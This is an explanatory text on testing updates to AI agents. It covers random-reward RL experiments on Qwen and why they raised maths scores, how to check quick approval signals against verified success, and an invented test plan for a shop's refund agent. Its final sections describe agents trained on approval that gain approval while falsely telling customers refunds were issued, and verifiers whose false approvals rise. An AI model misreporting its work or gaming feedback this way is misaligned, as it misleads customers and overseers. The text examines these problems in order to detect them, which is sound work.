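To test an update to an agent's memory, a developer can replace the stored lessons with meaningless text of the same length. Zhao and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with garbled lessons.

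Another control is to spend the cost of the update on retries instead, the baseline that Song and colleagues recommend for agents with memory. The comparison depends on how many sessions the agent handles before the next update. If training costs $5,000 and the agent handles 100,000 sessions, the same money would buy five cents of extra work per session. If it handles only 1,000, the money would buy $5 of extra work per session, which may be enough for several attempts.

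### Random rewards that raised maths scores

In the best-known experiment with control updates, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several language models on maths problems with GRPO, changing only the rule for giving rewards. The table shows the surprising results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
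|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain that correct rewards produced. Without this control, a researcher could easily have credited the whole gain to feedback about correctness.

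The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards, and models already trained with reinforcement learning gained little from almost any reward. The effect also depended on the problems. On problems from a 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

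Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code and had to generate the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

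Much of this benefit did not require training. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the skill to solve problems this way.

With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. The two kinds of training may therefore have worked in partly different ways, so subtracting 21.4 from 29.1 gives only a rough estimate of how much the model learned from the correct answers.

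### Why random rewards might help

Random rewards favour no answer on average, yet the model moved towards code. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so behaviour that is already common can increase more. In their tests, runs without clipping did not reproduce the steady gain, though some improved or declined by chance.

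Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, and calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

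They propose instead that stronger models lose less when rewards are random. If n of a model's G answers to a problem are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

n(G − n)/G.

With 16 answers, this quantity is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, but it is also 1.75 if only two are. In every case it equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided. The formula can help explain why a strong model would lose less, but not why it would improve.

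A simpler possibility is that the model had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

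Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. The model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internals for signs that it retrieves memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

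Some of the gain may also come from starting scores that were too low. According to Wu and colleagues, Qwen scores much lower when questions come in the official chat format, and much of the apparent improvement only restored the score it gets without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were too low, and quite a few trained models scored below the original model when it was measured properly. A fair comparison therefore tests the old version of an agent with its best prompt and settings.

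Memorised answers can't explain every case, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also saw gains on newly generated problems. They took two versions of OLMo-2, saved shortly before and shortly after its training moved on to more selected data, and trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. When trained on the earlier version's answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When trained on the later version's answers, the later version gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. The difference must come from the models themselves, since everything else was the same.

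The instructions also affected the results. When Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run exceeded 23%.

These best-run results call for caution, for the same reason as the result from the best of 20 prompts. In the test with the earlier version's answers, the later model's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The average gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best run also requires knowing the right answers, even though the training did not use them.

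The explanations are compatible, and the evidence suggests that random training sometimes makes a model rely more on a skill or memory it already has. Deployed agents have usually been through reinforcement learning already, so they may gain less from it. A control update is useful whatever the cause. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compared three ways of training without correct answers against random rewards. All three did better than random rewards, which is stronger evidence for them than a comparison with the untrained model alone.

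### Checking a quick signal against past tests

Developers can't wait months before every decision, so they need to know whether a quick signal, such as approval, predicts the slower outcome, such as success. This requires checking whether past updates that raised approval also raised success. As with surrogate endpoints in medicine, it isn't enough to show that approved sessions succeed more often than others.

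For each past randomised test, a developer can calculate the update's effect on approval after a week and on verified success after two months. Suppose approval rose in 25 of 40 such tests, and success later rose in 20 of those 25. If she had released updates based on approval alone, 80% of the releases would have increased verified success.

Several problems can make this record look better than it is:

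- **Shared luck.** If one group happens to get easier tasks, its approval and its success both rise. Forty updates that did nothing could therefore still show a correlation. The developer can avoid this by splitting the users in each test at random, then measuring approval in one half and success in the other.
- **Missing tests.** Teams often end a test early if approval falls. They then never find out whether success would have risen, so the record can't show how many good updates the signal rejected.
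- **Choice of signal.** If the developer tries 20 signals and keeps the one that best predicts success, its record is inflated like the score of the best prompt. She should choose the signal using some of the tests and check it on the others.

Even a good record may not apply to a new kind of update. If the true approval rate t stays the same, the change in approval is

(t − f₀) × (s₁ − s₀) + (1 − s₁) × (f₁ − f₀),

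where s is the success rate, f is the false approval rate, and 0 and 1 stand for the old and new versions. Suppose the past updates fixed broken tools and left f at 10%. The second term was then zero, and with t at 90%, each point of success added 0.8 points of approval. Now the developer trains on approval for the first time, and the rates change as in the audit example. The fall in success lowers approval by 2 points, but the rise in f to 40% raises it by 12. Going by the old record, she would conclude that success had risen.

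Gupta and Joshi report that the false approval rate of a model that checks answers without a reference solution rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger. A signal's track record is therefore most useful for judging updates similar to those already tested. The first update trained on the signal itself needs a direct check of whether the agent succeeds.

### A test plan for one update

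Suppose the shop from the kettle case has trained a new version of its support agent on customers' ratings and follow-up messages. The team is deciding whether to release it. The figures in this plan are invented.

The main outcome is whether the agent gave the customer the right refund under the shop's policy, with no staff correction, reopened request or bank dispute in the next 60 days. A person checks this in the shop's records and payment system without knowing which version handled the request. The outcome excludes customers' ratings. If the shop finds a missed refund, it pays the customer immediately but still counts the request as a failure.

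Before trying the new version on customers, the team runs 1,000 past requests in a copy of the shop's systems. It compares the new version with the old version, the old version given a second attempt, and three control versions trained on shuffled feedback. This shows how much of any gain seems to come from the feedback. The control versions never serve real customers, because the shuffled feedback may have made them worse.

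In the live test, the team randomly assigns 2,000 customers to each of the two main versions over two weeks and counts one request per customer. The old version keeps its original weights, prompt, tools and memory. With a success rate of about 80%, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 2.5 percentage points.

The team writes down three rules before the test starts:

1. It releases the new version only if the whole 95% interval for the change in success is above zero.
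2. It blocks the release if the interval for false refund announcements includes an increase of 2 points or more. These are cases where the agent tells a customer about a refund that never happened.
3. It looks at the results early only once, after 500 customers per version, using payment records from the first three days. It stops the test if the new version's success rate is more than 7.6 points lower, which is three standard errors.

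The early look can end the test but can't lead to a release, so it doesn't increase the chance of releasing a useless update.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 4,000 checks by people, six minutes each at $40 an hour | $16,000 |
| Training three control versions at $5,000 each | $15,000 |
| 6,000 runs in the copied systems at $0.50 each | $3,000 |
| Total | $34,000 |

An update with a true gain of four points would pass the first rule about 90% of the time, but one with a gain of two points would pass only about 35% of the time. To detect a two-point gain about 90% of the time, the team would need about 8,000 customers per version, raising the cost of the checks to $64,000. The team could save $16,500 by leaving out the control versions if it only needs to decide on the release and not learn why the update worked.

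Suppose the live test ends like this:

| | Old version | New version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by customers | 70% | 78% | +8.0 (5.3 to 10.7) |
| Request handled properly | 80% | 79% | −1.0 (−3.5 to 1.5) |
| False refund announcements | 3.0% | 5.5% | +2.5 (1.3 to 3.7) |

The team blocks the release under both of the first two rules. False refund announcements have clearly become more common, and the test gives no good evidence that the new version handles more requests properly, though it doesn't show that it handles fewer. The team can now read the 110 conversations in which the new version announced a refund that never happened, and count how many of those conversations the customers had approved.
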